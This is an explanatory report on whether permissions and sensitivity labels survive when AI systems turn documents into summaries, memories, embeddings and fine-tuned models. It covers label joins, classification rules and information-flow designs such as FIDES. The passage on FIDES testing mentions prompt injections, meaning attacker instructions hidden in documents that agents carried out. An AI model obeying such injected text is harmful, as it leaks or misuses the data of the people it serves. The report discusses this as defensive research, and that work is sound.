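# Whether permissions and sensitivity labels survive when AI creates derived artifacts

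## Labels, permissions and the things AI makes from documents

Organisations restrict their documents with permissions, which limit who may open a file, and sensitivity labels, which show staff how to handle it. AI systems now read many of those files and turn them into things such as summaries, stored memories, search indexes and retrained models. These can contain the substance of a restricted document, but whether they keep its restrictions depends on the software that made them.

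Protections currently carry over to only some of what AI makes from documents. Some office products copy labels to new files. Microsoft says its office suite's assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, does this in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. Agent memories, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) and model weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) often have no label or list of permitted readers. Deleting the original often doesn't delete what an AI system made from it. In ChatGPT, for example, deleting a chat does not automatically delete a separate saved memory that came from it, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

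A *source* is an original item, such as a document, a message or a database record. A *derived artifact*, or *derivative*, is anything that a model or data pipeline makes from sources. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) makes the same distinction within an agent's memory, between inputs the agent received and text or vectors it wrote from other items. Derivatives can have their own derivatives. In one of the paper's examples, an agent summarises Monday's messages, then uses that summary on Tuesday to write a weekly profile, so the profile depends on messages the agent never reopened.

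### Permissions and sensitivity labels

A *permission* is a rule about which people or programs may read an item. Systems usually keep permissions in an *access control list*, which the US standards institute NIST defines in its glossary as a list of the entities that may use a resource, with their access rights. An item's *reader set* is the people its permissions allow to read it.

A *sensitivity label* is a mark such as Internal or Confidential that states how people and software must handle an item. NIST's glossary entry *label* describes a security label as information that represents the security level of an object. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* explains that Office, which many large organisations use, stores the label in clear text in the file's metadata (data about the file that travels with its content). According to the same page, an item can have only one label from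 its organisation, and administrators rank the labels by priority, normally with the most restrictive highest.

A sensitivity label does not by itself determine who can open a file. A salary file and a legal memo can both be labeled Confidential even though HR can open only the salary file and the lawyers only the memo. People confuse labels with permissions partly because a label can also set permissions. An administrator can configure the Confidential label to encrypt the file and name the people who may open it. If the administrator configures no protection, the label is only a visible classification.

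In Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for long tasks across several apps, a new document inherits its source's label and that label's protection settings. Microsoft notes that if someone encrypted the source without using a label, new items do not automatically inherit the protection. Encryption without a label restricts readers just as much, but Cowork passes on protection only through labels.

### Why a copy is easier than a paraphrase

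Software can detect when a file is copied and, because the original and the copy both exist at that moment, can apply a rule to the pair. Sensitivity labels survive copying more easily than permissions do because they are stored in the file's own metadata and move with it. According to Microsoft, if someone saves a labelled file to a personal device or a network share, the protection settings still apply when an Office app opens it.

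Permissions are less reliable, even for plain copies. Microsoft's *Examine permissions when copying and moving files* explains that an ordinary Windows copy takes on the permissions of the destination folder, and that a copy to a drive whose format doesn't support permissions, such as an old FAT disk, loses them altogether. Some tools can preserve permissions on request. The Windows command Robocopy, for example, has a switch that copies the access control list too. Google Drive offers a similar choice for its own labels, which are general-purpose tags and not necessarily about sensitivity. Google's *REST Resource*, a reference page for developers, lists three settings: the label is always copied with the file, is not copied by default, or is copied only if the person making the copy could have applied it.

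When a language model paraphrases a document, the new text doesn't carry the old file's metadata. It may not share a single phrase with the source either, which defeats software that looks for known strings. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about data loss prevention tools, which scan outgoing text for patterns such as personal identifiers. Those tools cannot determine whether a model's answer to a user came from training data that the user may not read. For a restriction to carry over to a paraphrase, the software around the model has to track the model's inputs and apply a rule to its output.

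### The salary file and the roadmap

Suppose a company has two files. The salary file, labeled Confidential, gives an engineer's starting pay as €80,000. The product roadmap, labeled Internal, includes a June launch that needs two more engineers. Alice works in HR, Bob is an engineer and Carol is a manager. Carol has permission to read both files. She asks the company's AI assistant to help prepare a planning meeting, and it produces four derivatives.

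| Item | Content | Label | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary file (source) | An engineer starts at €80,000 | Confidential | Alice, Carol |
| Product roadmap (source) | The June launch needs two more engineers | Internal | Alice, Bob, Carol |
| Summary | "The June launch needs two more engineers, at €80,000 each" | To be decided | To be decided |
| Memory entry | "Staffing the June launch adds €160,000 a year in pay" | To be decided | To be decided |
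| Embedding | A list of numbers computed from the summary | To be decided | To be decided |
| Fine-tuned model | Weights adjusted by training on both files | To be decided | To be decided |

Bob would learn the salary directly from the summary. The memory entry is harder to deal with, because the figure of €160,000 appears in neither source and a search for "80,000" would not find the entry. But Bob can read the roadmap and knows that the launch needs two engineers, so he can halve the figure to get the salary.

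### How each derivative comes about

**The summary.** The assistant's software builds a prompt, a long piece of text containing Carol's request and the contents of the two files. The model then generates the summary a word or part of a word at a time, and anything in the prompt can influence each step. In the example, one sentence combines a fact from the roadmap with one from the salary file, so the output has no boundary between Internal and Confidential material. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* states that labels do not apply directly to Copilot prompts or responses. If the material Copilot read has no label, the output has none either, unless the app or an existing policy adds one.

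This can happen even if Carol never opens the files. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The model can therefore use company documents without being trained on them. Because the software chooses the passages, the user may not know which files they came from.

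**The memory entry.** An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, and many agents keep a long-term memory between sessions. Ameur and colleagues describe how memory software such as the open-source mem0 updates this memory. When new messages arrive, the software looks up related memories and gives them to a language model, along with the new messages and a few recent ones. The model writes new entries, such as extracted facts, corrections to older facts or session summaries. The software stores each entry so that a later search can bring it back into a prompt, and after a few rounds the model is writing new entries based partly on old ones.

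In one run, Ameur and colleagues had a model process 2,795 conversational turns, from which it wrote 967 derived memories. They had planted 35 secrets in the conversations, such as a door code. The model copied the exact secret into a derived memory in 14 cases, and at least the secret's topic in 22. The model was small, at 1.5 billion parameters, so these rates may not be typical of current assistants. But the results show that an agent can copy a secret into its memory during ordinary note-taking, with no attacker involved.

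*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, proposes that a well-governed memory entry would need the remembered content plus fields for who authorised its use, where the agent may use it, which sources it came from, and several others. The survey finds that most memory systems explicitly represent only the content. Provenance, the record of origins, is usually lost first, because summarising merges many sourced episodes into one unsourced statement.

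*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) reports that every current memory system controls who may access a stored result and that none tracks how the system derived it. Both claims seem too sweeping. Ding and colleagues find access controls much more limited, and *MemOS* (2025) describes a design that attaches provenance to every memory and checks the user's identity on each request. Ding and colleagues do agree that most systems lack a usable record of where a memory came from. That a stored result often carries no restrictions is about the strongest claim the evidence supports.

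To make text searchable by meaning, software usually cuts documents into passages called chunks and runs each one through an embedding model, which returns a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. One widely used OpenAI model returns 1,536 numbers per chunk. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so a search engine can embed a question and return the stored passages whose embeddings are closest. If Bob asks what the June launch will cost, the summary's embedding will probably be a close match, and the engine will return the summary unless something filters it out.

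That filter needs label or permission data, which the index may not contain. In Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service, the setup wizard creates an index with five fields for each chunk: an identifier for the chunk, an identifier for its parent document, the text, the title and the vector (the list of numbers). None of the five holds a label or a permission. Microsoft explains that a query can't filter on the vector itself, so any access check has to use a separate field stored next to it. Microsoft offers a field for sensitivity labels as a preview feature. It says an administrator has to switch the feature on when creating the index and, where the software splits documents, map the label onto every chunk.

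**The fine-tuned model.** *Fine-tuning* means training a model further, after its general training, on a smaller set of data, here the two files. This makes many small changes to the model's weights so that it becomes better at producing text like the examples. Both files influence the same weights. Afterwards, no passage or database row in the model holds the salary figure, although the model may well produce it when someone asks.

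The company can control who uses the model as a whole, but it has no simple way to put a Confidential label on the part that came from the salary file. Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft warn that training a model on several departments' data without access controls removes the separation between those departments' data. They also stress that a model can leak information it has not memorised word for word, for example by paraphrasing a pay policy, and that an employee can trigger this by accident while drafting an email.

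### Two separate questions

One question is which label the summary should get when the assistant writes it, and who should be able to read it. The usual proposal is that a derivative should be at least as restricted as each of its inputs. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for agent memory, allows derived memory to be used only where all of its inputs may be used. Under that rule, Alice and Carol could read the summary, but Bob could not.

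The other question is what happens to the summary afterwards. Suppose it is correctly labelled Confidential at first, with access for Alice and Carol. In March Carol changes jobs and loses access to the salary file, but the summary's access list still includes her. In April Alice deletes the salary file, but the summary still contains the €80,000. Or the company decides to publish its pay scales, so the salary file becomes Internal and Bob can open it, but the summary stays Confidential and he can't open it.

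Ding and colleagues treat these as separate requirements for agent memory. The first, *scope non-expansion*, means that no operation may silently widen the set of users or tasks that can draw on a piece of information. The second includes *deletion propagation*, which means that deleting a record must also delete the summaries, embeddings and other items derived from it. A system can meet either requirement and fail the other. If a memory entry has a complete list of its sources but no label, it is exposed to Bob, although the company could still find and remove it later. A correctly labelled summary is protected from Bob, but without a list of its sources, nobody will know to look for it when the salary file is deleted.

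Derived artifacts can easily miss a later deletion or permission change at the source. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which deleting only the raw record made the information no harder to recover from the agent's summaries. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem in user profiles, where a claim about a person can stay active after the conversation behind it is gone. Even when a system carries permissions over, they can become outdated. Azure AI Search can check each query against copies of the source permissions stored in its index, but Microsoft cautions that a change at the source affects search results only after the next synchronisation.

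Both questions depend on knowing what went into a derivative, but for different lengths of time. The assistant needs a list of the summary's sources only while writing it, so that it can label the summary. The company needs to keep that list for as long as the summary, or anything made from it, exists, so that it can respond when Carol changes jobs or Alice deletes the salary file.

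## Which label a derived artifact should carry

In the 1970s, mainly with military computers in mind, computer scientists formalised the rule that a derivative should be at least as restricted as each of its inputs. The US government has a similar rule for people who summarise classified documents. The two rules usually give the same label, but the first bases it on what the writer read and the second on what the new text reveals.

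### The join and the intersection

In 1976 Dorothy Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, described a secure system in terms of a set of labels, a relation that fixes where information with each label may flow, and an operator, written ⊕, that gives the label for a combination. For a derivative d made from sources s₁ to sₙ, the rule is:

label(d) = label(s₁) ⊕ label(s₂) ⊕ … ⊕ label(sₙ)

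The operator for combining labels is the *join* (⊕), the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each label being combined. When labels have a simple ranking, the join is the highest one, so Internal ⊕ Confidential = Confidential.

Denning argued that a consistent system needs this operator. Suppose a program may not copy the value a into a file, but may write the sum a + b there. By setting b to zero, it could copy a anyway. So the label of a result has to be at least as restrictive as the label of each input. She also required that if a and b may each go into a file, their combination may go there too, since a program could put both in the file and combine them afterwards. This keeps the join from being stricter than necessary.

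Software can apply the join in any order or grouping and get the same result. A memory entry written from the summary and the roadmap therefore gets the same label as one written from the two original files. An embedding of the summary gets the summary's label. The label never becomes less strict, however many times a model rewrites the material.

Labels don't have to form a single ranking. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives the example of a personnel database with salary and medical information. Neither category outranks the other, so a record that combines them gets the label {salary, medical}, and a reader needs clearance for both. Military labels often pair a level with a set of categories, and the join takes the higher level and combines the categories. For example, combining a Top Secret item in category A with a Secret item in category B gives a Top Secret item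 in categories A and B.

Permissions follow the same logic in the opposite direction, because a stricter permission means fewer readers. A person may read the derivative only if they may read every source, so its reader set is the intersection of the sources' reader sets:

readers(d) = readers(s₁) ∩ readers(s₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(sₙ)

In the running example, Alice and Carol can read the salary file, and Alice, Bob and Carol can read the roadmap. The intersection is Alice and Carol, so Carol's summary is Confidential and only those two can read it. The same applies to the memory entry, the embedding and the fine-tuned model, since all of them depend on both files. Bob therefore can't use the model at all, even to ask about the roadmap.

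A system needs both calculations. The salary file and the legal memo from the previous section are both Confidential but have no readers in common. A summary of the two is also Confidential, but that label doesn't show who may open it. The intersection of the reader sets is empty, so nobody may. This can't happen if the assistant works with the permissions of the person who asked, because that person must have access to every file the assistant opened. But a background agent with its own broad access could easily fill its memory with entries that no employee may read.

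### No read up, no write down

Calculating a label doesn't stop anyone from putting the text somewhere less protected. The best-known rules for preventing that come from a model that Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began to develop at MITRE, a US research organisation. In Sandhu's version, every running program has a label, just as every file does, and two conditions apply:

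- **No read up:** a program may read a file only if label(program) ≥ label(file).
- **No write down:** a program may write to a file only if label(program) ≤ label(file).

Here ≥ means "at least as restrictive as". Suppose Carol asks the assistant to post its summary in the engineering team's channel, which Bob reads. The channel is labelled Internal. The assistant has to run at Confidential to open the salary file, so it can't write to an Internal channel. It can still save the summary as a new Confidential file.

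Sandhu shows why read permissions alone are not enough. Tom lets Dick read a private file but doesn't want Harry to see it. Dick copies the contents into a new file and, as its creator, gives Harry access. Dick may do this unknowingly, because Harry could have supplied him with a text editor that secretly makes the copy. The no-write-down rule prevents this if Harry has a lower clearance than Tom and Dick. If all three have the same clearance, the rule doesn't help, and the system also needs to carry over the original file's set of permitted readers.

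The no-write-down rule applies to programs, not people. Someone with a Secret clearance may write an unclassified document, provided they log in at the unclassified level, because the organisation trusts them to leave the secrets out. Nobody knows in general what a program does with the data it reads, so Sandhu assumes that anything it reads may end up in anything it writes. Carol can therefore log in at the Internal level and tell the engineers that the June launch needs two more people, but the assistant can't post the same sentence because it has opened the salary file.

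Language models fit this division awkwardly. A model can follow an instruction to leave out the salary, as Carol would, but the company can't be sure it will do so every time. For labelling, it seems safer to treat the model as a program.

### How the US government marks a summary

US officials face the same problem when they summarise classified documents by hand. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) defines this procedure, called *derivative classification*, as putting classified information into a new form, for example by paraphrasing it or building it into another document, and marking the result to match the source. The order's levels, from highest to lowest, are Top Secret, Secret and Confidential. In the running example, Confidential is instead the higher of the company's two labels.

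A paraphrase keeps its source's marking because the order protects information, which it defines as knowledge that can be communicated, whatever its physical form. Officials set the level according to the damage that disclosure could do, and new wording doesn't reduce that damage. A person who summarises a classified document doesn't need the authority to classify anything, but must respect the original classification decision and carry its marking forward.

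ClearanceJobs' *What You Need to Know About Derivative Classification* (2020) describes a typical case in which an employee condenses four documents, two of them Secret and one Top Secret, into a one-page briefing. The employee uses only a few sentences of Top Secret material, but the whole page becomes Top Secret.

That page would look less restrictive if each paragraph had its own marking. eCFR's *Identification and Markings* requires officials to mark every portion of a classified document, ordinarily a paragraph, with a symbol such as (TS) for Top Secret or (U) for Unclassified. Each symbol reflects only that portion's content, and the whole document takes the highest level of any portion. A later writer who uses only the (U) paragraphs of a Top Secret report can produce an unclassified summary. Under Obama's order, writers should also, where practicable, put a small amount of classified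 material in a separate addendum so that the rest can circulate more widely.

The government marks a document according to the information it contains, which is more permissive than taking the join of the labels on every file the writer opened. An analyst can read a Top Secret report and still write something unclassified, because the sources' markings matter only for the parts the analyst used.

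Carol's assistant could try the same thing. Its summary puts the staffing need and the salary in one sentence, which has to be Confidential. The assistant could instead write two bullet points, "The June launch needs two more engineers", marked Internal, and "An engineer starts at €80,000", marked Confidential, and show Bob only the first. But if the model had both files in its prompt when it wrote the first bullet point, the company can't rule out that the salary file influenced it. Generating that bullet point from the roadmap alone would remove the doubt.

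The federal rules also cover text that a computer assembles on request, such as the result of a database query, which is probably the closest existing parallel to an AI assistant's answer. If the system can determine the actual marking, it has to display it. Otherwise, the output carries the highest level of anything in the database, with a warning that readers may not use it as a source for derivative classification. According to eCFR, the warning should refer them to the official classification guides instead. This prevents an overly high marking from spreading into later documents. In most agent memories, by contrast, the model routinely uses old entries as sources for new ones.

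### When harmless files become sensitive together

A combination can be more sensitive than its most sensitive part, in which case the join gives too low a label. Suppose the company has two other files, both labelled Internal and open to Bob. A budget sheet shows €240,000 a year in starting pay for the payments team's new hires. A welcome note lists three new engineers, the team's only new hires, all on the standard starting salary. Anyone who reads both can work out that an engineer starts at €80,000, which the company treats as Confidential.

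If the assistant writes that figure in a report based on the two files, the join gives the report the wrong label. Joining any label with itself returns the same label, so Internal ⊕ Internal is Internal.

Giving the files separate categories doesn't solve the problem. The company could label them {budget} and {staff}, so that the report gets the higher label {budget, staff}. But Bob needs clearance for both categories to keep reading both files, and that clearance also lets him read the report. Reader sets have the same problem, because if Bob is in both sets, he is also in their intersection. This follows from Denning's requirement that if two items may each go somewhere, their combination may go there too. The company wants Bob to be able to read each file but not the report that combines them, and no join can express that.

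In US law, this is *classification by compilation*. Under Obama's order, a collection of unclassified items may be classified if it reveals an association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the separate items don't reveal. A document can therefore be Secret even though every paragraph is marked (U). An official with original classification authority has to make that decision, and the document must include an explanation of when the combination is classified and when it isn't.

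Bass, Albanese and Zampieri, in *DISC* (2024), put the point in a formula. They first write a document's level as equal to the highest level among its paragraphs, then replace the equals sign with an inequality:

level(document) ≥ highest level of any paragraph

So the join gives only a minimum. Software can calculate it from the sources' labels, but finding out whether the right label is higher requires checking the content or asking someone who knows the subject.

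Restricting the report is useful even though Bob could do the division himself, because without it he would have to find both files and think of combining them. An assistant that searches thousands of Internal files can make such connections without anyone asking for them. A stricter option is to let each person read only one of the two files. Sandhu describes a policy of this type at consulting firms, the *Chinese Wall*, under which a consultant who has seen one bank's confidential information loses access to every other bank's. The policy is meant to prevent conflicts of interest, but a company could use the same mechanism to keep people from combining files that are sensitive only together. The drawback is that Bob would lose access to a file that is harmless by itself.

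### What the government has told agencies about AI

In March 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the US classification system, issued Notice 2026-01 on the use of AI. ISOO (2026) confirmed that the existing rules for classified information and *controlled unclassified information*, which is sensitive but below the classified levels, apply to AI systems. Agency staff may not enter either type into an AI system that is internet-enabled, depends on infrastructure outside the agency's control, or connects to environments without the necessary approval. ISOO also calls on agencies to update their policies and advises them to involve their security, technology and classification staff in deciding which systems may handle the information.

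The notice is almost entirely about what goes into an AI system. It describes "open" systems that may change their internal parameters in response to new data, but gives no rule for labelling a model that has learned from classified material or for labelling AI outputs. The existing definition of derivative classification seems broad enough to cover an AI summary, since it includes generating information "in new form". But the order requires a trained person, identified by name or personal identifier, to apply the markings, and ISOO doesn't explain who that person is when a model writes thousands of summaries a day.

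*AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with other US bodies and its counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, gives more direct advice. It recommends that organisations generally classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input data, which amounts to labelling by origin. This is non-binding guidance on good practice.

### Label by origin or by content

*Labelling by origin* means calculating the derivative's label from its inputs, regardless of what the text contains. Its advantage is that the software doesn't need to interpret the text. The memory entry "Staffing the June launch adds €160,000 a year in pay" looks like an ordinary budget note, and an embedding is unreadable to a person, but both get the right label if the system has a record of their inputs.

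Labelling by origin also covers information that reaches the output indirectly. Denning gives the example of a program that sets b to zero only if a is zero. If b starts with another value and keeps it, an observer learns that a isn't zero, although the program never copied a's value. Similarly, an assistant that reads the salary file and reports only that "the launch is over budget" has revealed something about pay.

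The rule also restricts a lot of harmless text. If the assistant opens the salary file and then writes a summary that uses only the roadmap, the summary is still Confidential, and Bob can't read facts he could look up himself. When this happens at every step, nearly everything ends up restricted, a problem known as *overtaint*. Labelling by origin also depends on correct source labels. If Alice forgot to label the salary file, its derivatives inherit no label from it. Labelling by origin also misses compilations, as the budget sheet and welcome note show.

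*Labelling by content* means having a person or a classifier read the derivative and decide how sensitive it is. This could let Bob see the harmless summary. It could also catch a salary figure from an unlabelled file, and perhaps recognise that two Internal facts together reveal a Confidential one. It is also closer to what human derivative classifiers do, except that they can check the markings on their sources. But the reviewer can be wrong, and a label that is too low discloses restricted information.

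In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* (2025), Gelbard and Hamilton of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, tested how well software can do this. They trained several models on declassified government documents from the DISC dataset to predict each document's original level. DeBERTa, the language model they highlight for its results on Top Secret documents, reached a macro F1 score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect. This score balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every level equal weight. The model found over 70% of the Top Secret documents and gave the rest too low a level. Older methods had similar overall accuracy but were worse at finding Top Secret documents.

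The data limit how much anyone can conclude from this. DISC contains 2,450 documents, but only 146 were originally Top Secret. Bass and colleagues count 132 of these in one collection on US-China relations, so a model might do fairly well by learning which topics tend to be Top Secret. The human labels are also unreliable. Bass and colleagues found a text about Taiwan's air defences that the archive listed as unclassified but their model marked as classified, and they concluded that the model was probably right. Gelbard and Hamilton themselves caution that the training data were limited and the labels uncertain.

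Later results are much better. Sariçiçek and Dener (2026), in *SACHN-DeBERTa-v3-Large*, removed the classification markings from two sets of diplomatic records so that a model couldn't read off the answer. Their specialised classifier correctly labelled 96% of 9,005 leaked cables with three classification levels, and 92% of 24,706 historical US records with four. They also fine-tuned three general-purpose language models, the best of which reached only 64%. Those models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and are far weaker than today's best, so we can infer little from their scores about what a current model could do.

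Even 92% accuracy means a wrong label for about one document in thirteen. All these tests also used whole documents written by people, which give a classifier much more information than a one-line memory entry. To recognise that €160,000 is sensitive, a classifier would need to know that the launch requires two engineers and that their pay is Confidential. Sandia National Laboratories' *Getting Started with Classified* makes a similar point about human reviewers, who train on specific technologies because information that is unclassified for one may be classified in other circumstances.

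US practice suggests a way to combine the two approaches. When an official with classification authority has significant doubt about the right level, Obama's order calls for the lower one. But Sandia National Laboratories tells staff who are unsure how to mark new material on a classified computer to use the highest level the system is approved for until an authorised reviewer has looked at it. AI output is much more like the material in Sandia's rule, since it is also new and unreviewed.

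A company could therefore use the join and the intersection as defaults and let a content classifier tighten but never loosen them. A mistake by the classifier could then hide something unnecessarily but couldn't expose anything the defaults protect. If the classifier recognised the €80,000 in the report based on the two Internal files, it could raise the report to Confidential and limit it to Alice and Carol. If the assistant wrote a summary that mentioned only the staffing need, the summary would stay Confidential until someone with authority over the salary file, such as Alice, confirmed it was safe to show Bob.

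## Tracking labels through a language model

The join and the intersection both need a list of inputs, which software can build line by line in an ordinary program. The line `total = pay × 2` gives `total` the label of `pay`, and a line that never mentions `pay` doesn't pick up its label. *Information-flow control* means attaching labels to data, carrying them through each computation, and checking them before the data leaves the system.

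A language model reads its prompt as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and processes those from the salary file and the roadmap together in the same multiplications. Any token in the prompt may have affected any token in the answer, if only slightly, so the only label certain to be strict enough for the answer is the join of the labels of everything in the prompt.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, holds that a system can't safely assume anything narrower today. It treats separating the sources inside a model as an open research problem and suggests fuzzy, quantitative labels as one direction.

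### How overtaint builds up

Suppose Carol works with the assistant over two sessions, and the software applies the safe rule at every step.

| Step | What the assistant does | Where the facts come from | Label | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the features in the June launch | Roadmap | Internal | Alice, Bob, Carol |
| 2 | Opens the salary file and writes the summary | Both files | Confidential | Alice, Carol |
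| 3 | Tells Carol the launch date | Roadmap | Confidential | Alice, Carol |
| 4 | Saves the launch date as a memory entry | Roadmap | Confidential | Alice, Carol |
| 5 | A week later, drafts a test plan from that entry and an Internal bug list | Roadmap, bug list | Confidential | Alice, Carol |

Only the summary in step 2 needs its Confidential label. Bob can't open the test plan he is supposed to carry out, even though every fact in it comes from files he may read. The set of people allowed to read the assistant's output can also shrink as it opens more files. If it had also opened a file that only Carol and the finance director may read, only Carol could read anything it wrote afterwards.

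*Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for AI agents, still joins the labels of all of a command's inputs into one label. A file's label covers all its contents and persists across sessions, and any command that later reads the file takes on that label too.

### FIDES: hiding data from the planner

One way to limit overtaint is to keep restricted text out of the model's prompt until it is needed. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft design called FIDES that does this. Its central component is the *planner*, which uses a language model to decide which tool to call next. A tool is a function such as "read this file" or "send this message".

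In a basic planner with labels, every tool result goes into the conversation, and the conversation's label is the join of the labels of everything in it. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation has, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the contents just before the call.

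Suppose the conversation is labelled Internal, and Carol asks the assistant to send Alice a summary of both files and to tell the engineering channel how many people the launch needs:

1. The planner reads the roadmap. The conversation stays Internal.
2. The planner calls the tool that reads the salary file. The software puts the result in a variable, `#salary`, labelled Confidential. The conversation still stays Internal.
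3. The planner asks a second, *quarantined* model, which has no tools, to summarise the roadmap and `#salary`. The software stores the answer as `#summary` and labels it with the join, Confidential.
4. The planner sends `#summary` to Alice. The software checks that she may read it and lets the message through.
5. The planner writes "The June launch needs two more engineers" and sends it to the channel. The planner's model never saw the salary, so the message is Internal and Bob can read it.

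Under the no-write-down rule, the assistant couldn't post that last sentence once it had opened the salary file. FIDES allows it because the label follows what the planner's model has read, and not everything the assistant has touched. At each call that sends text out, the software can enforce this condition:

readers(channel) ⊆ readers(text)

Everyone who can see the channel must be allowed to read the text. Ordinary code checks this, so the model can't bypass the check even if it makes a mistake or is manipulated.

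Sometimes the planner can't choose its next step without seeing what a variable holds. FIDES lets it inspect the variable, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a follow-up to FIDES, a similar system called CaMeL doesn't allow this, so its plans can't depend on what its tools return. Instead of inspecting the variable, the FIDES planner can also ask the quarantined model a question with a fixed form of answer, such as yes or no. The form becomes part of the answer's label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from a Confidential file while blocking free text from it.

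FIDES guarantees only *explicit secrecy*, which covers data that the agent passes along directly. Suppose Carol tells the assistant to post a paragraph of the roadmap to the channel only if starting pay is above €75,000. The paragraph is Internal, so a policy that checks only the text would let it through, but Bob could infer something about pay from its arrival. Costa and colleagues argue that closing this gap would essentially mean banning all less restricted output once the agent has read anything restricted.

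Other designs cover such *implicit flows*. *SPA* (2026) adds the label of a condition to every step that depends on it, so it would treat the posting itself as Confidential. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small formal language for agent programs and proves *noninterference*, which means roughly that changing the secret inputs can't change what a less privileged reader sees. Because models are random, the guarantee applies to the probabilities of what that reader sees. It doesn't cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes.

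Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. It also includes *prompt injections*, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document or message for the agent to follow. An ordinary planner without checks carried out 152 of them. With policy checks, none succeeded against any planner. The percentages of tasks completed when nobody was attacking, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, show what the checks cost:

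| Planner | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Overtaint is worst in the second row, where the Slack score falls from 93% to 20%. FIDES recovers part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where most tools were allowed to run on untrusted data anyway and GPT-4o had trouble with the variables. On average, FIDES beat the basic planner with checks by 8 percentage points, and by 16 with the stronger o1 model. Both models are old, so a current one would probably do better.

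In the experiments, FIDES hid data in variables only when the data's *integrity label*, which records whether the system trusts the data, was stricter than the conversation's. It didn't hide data for being confidential. The mechanism is the same for both kinds of label, but these scores don't show how much of Carol's work would survive if the labels restricted who may read the data.

FIDES also takes more steps, since each question to the quarantined model adds a turn. Each turn uses time and tokens, and the prototype makes one call at a time. With o1 as the model, FIDES lowered task completion by 6.3% even with its checks switched off.

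### Dropping inputs that didn't matter

In step 3 of the example, the assistant had both files in its prompt but needed only the roadmap. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, look for such cases and produce the answer again without the unnecessary files. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and keep its answer, y.
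2. For each label that is less strict than the join, remove every document above that label.
3. Measure how surprising y would be to the model given only the remaining documents. If it is not much more surprising than before, the label is a candidate.
4. Choose a candidate, run the model again on only those documents, and return the new answer with the new label.

The measure in step 3 is *perplexity*, which is low when the model finds a text predictable. For the full set of documents C and the subset C′ that a candidate label allows, the test is:

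perplexity(y given C′) − perplexity(y given C) ≤ λ

Here λ is a tolerance that the developer sets. The launch date would still be predictable without the salary file, so that answer can become Internal. Removing the file would make "€80,000" in the summary hard to predict, so perplexity would rise sharply and the summary would stay Confidential.

The second run makes the method safe. The influence test can be wrong, and an attacker might mislead it, but the software discards the first answer and returns one that the model wrote without the removed documents. A mistake can therefore make the answer worse, but it can't put the salary in a message to Bob. One small leak remains because the choice of label depends on the full prompt. Someone who sees that an answer is labeled Internal learns that the Confidential files didn't matter much to it.

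Siddiqui and colleagues first tested the method on made-up personal records, with 14 documents per question, each with its own label. Out of about 16,000 possible label combinations, the method found exactly the right one for 86% of questions. When Llama 2, an open model from Meta, was asked which documents it had used, the small version answered exactly right for 2% of questions and the large version for 13%. An agent's own account of its sources therefore seems a poor basis for labels, though newer models are probably better at identifying their sources.

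Results were weaker on news articles, which are closer to real documents. With the small model and a search step that always found the relevant articles, the method reached the best possible label in 57% of the cases where an improvement was possible. In 23% of the cases where it relaxed a label, it had dropped an article that the answer needed. In a test on 40 hand-written agent conversations, it gave a more permissive label than the baseline in over 85% of cases, presumably counting only the 20 where that was possible. The news and agent tests used labels for trustworthiness, not secrecy.

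The amount of extra computation depends on how many different labels are in the prompt. With only Internal and Confidential, the software needs one extra check and, if the check succeeds, one more run. With reader sets, nearly every file could have a different label, and in the worst case the number of model calls grows exponentially with the number of documents. The results are very sensitive to λ, which a company would have to tune.

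### APPA: what to do after a block

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cautious rule and focuses on what happens after the rule blocks something. An agent's label in this system consists of a trust level and the set of people who may read what the agent has seen. Each new input can lower the level or shrink the set, but no input can reverse either change.

The software checks each tool call twice. Before the call, it works out what the agent's label would be afterwards. This matters for tools that read and send data in a single call, such as a test tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company. Checking only the agent's current label would miss the problem, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. After the call, the software checks what the tool returned before the model sees it.

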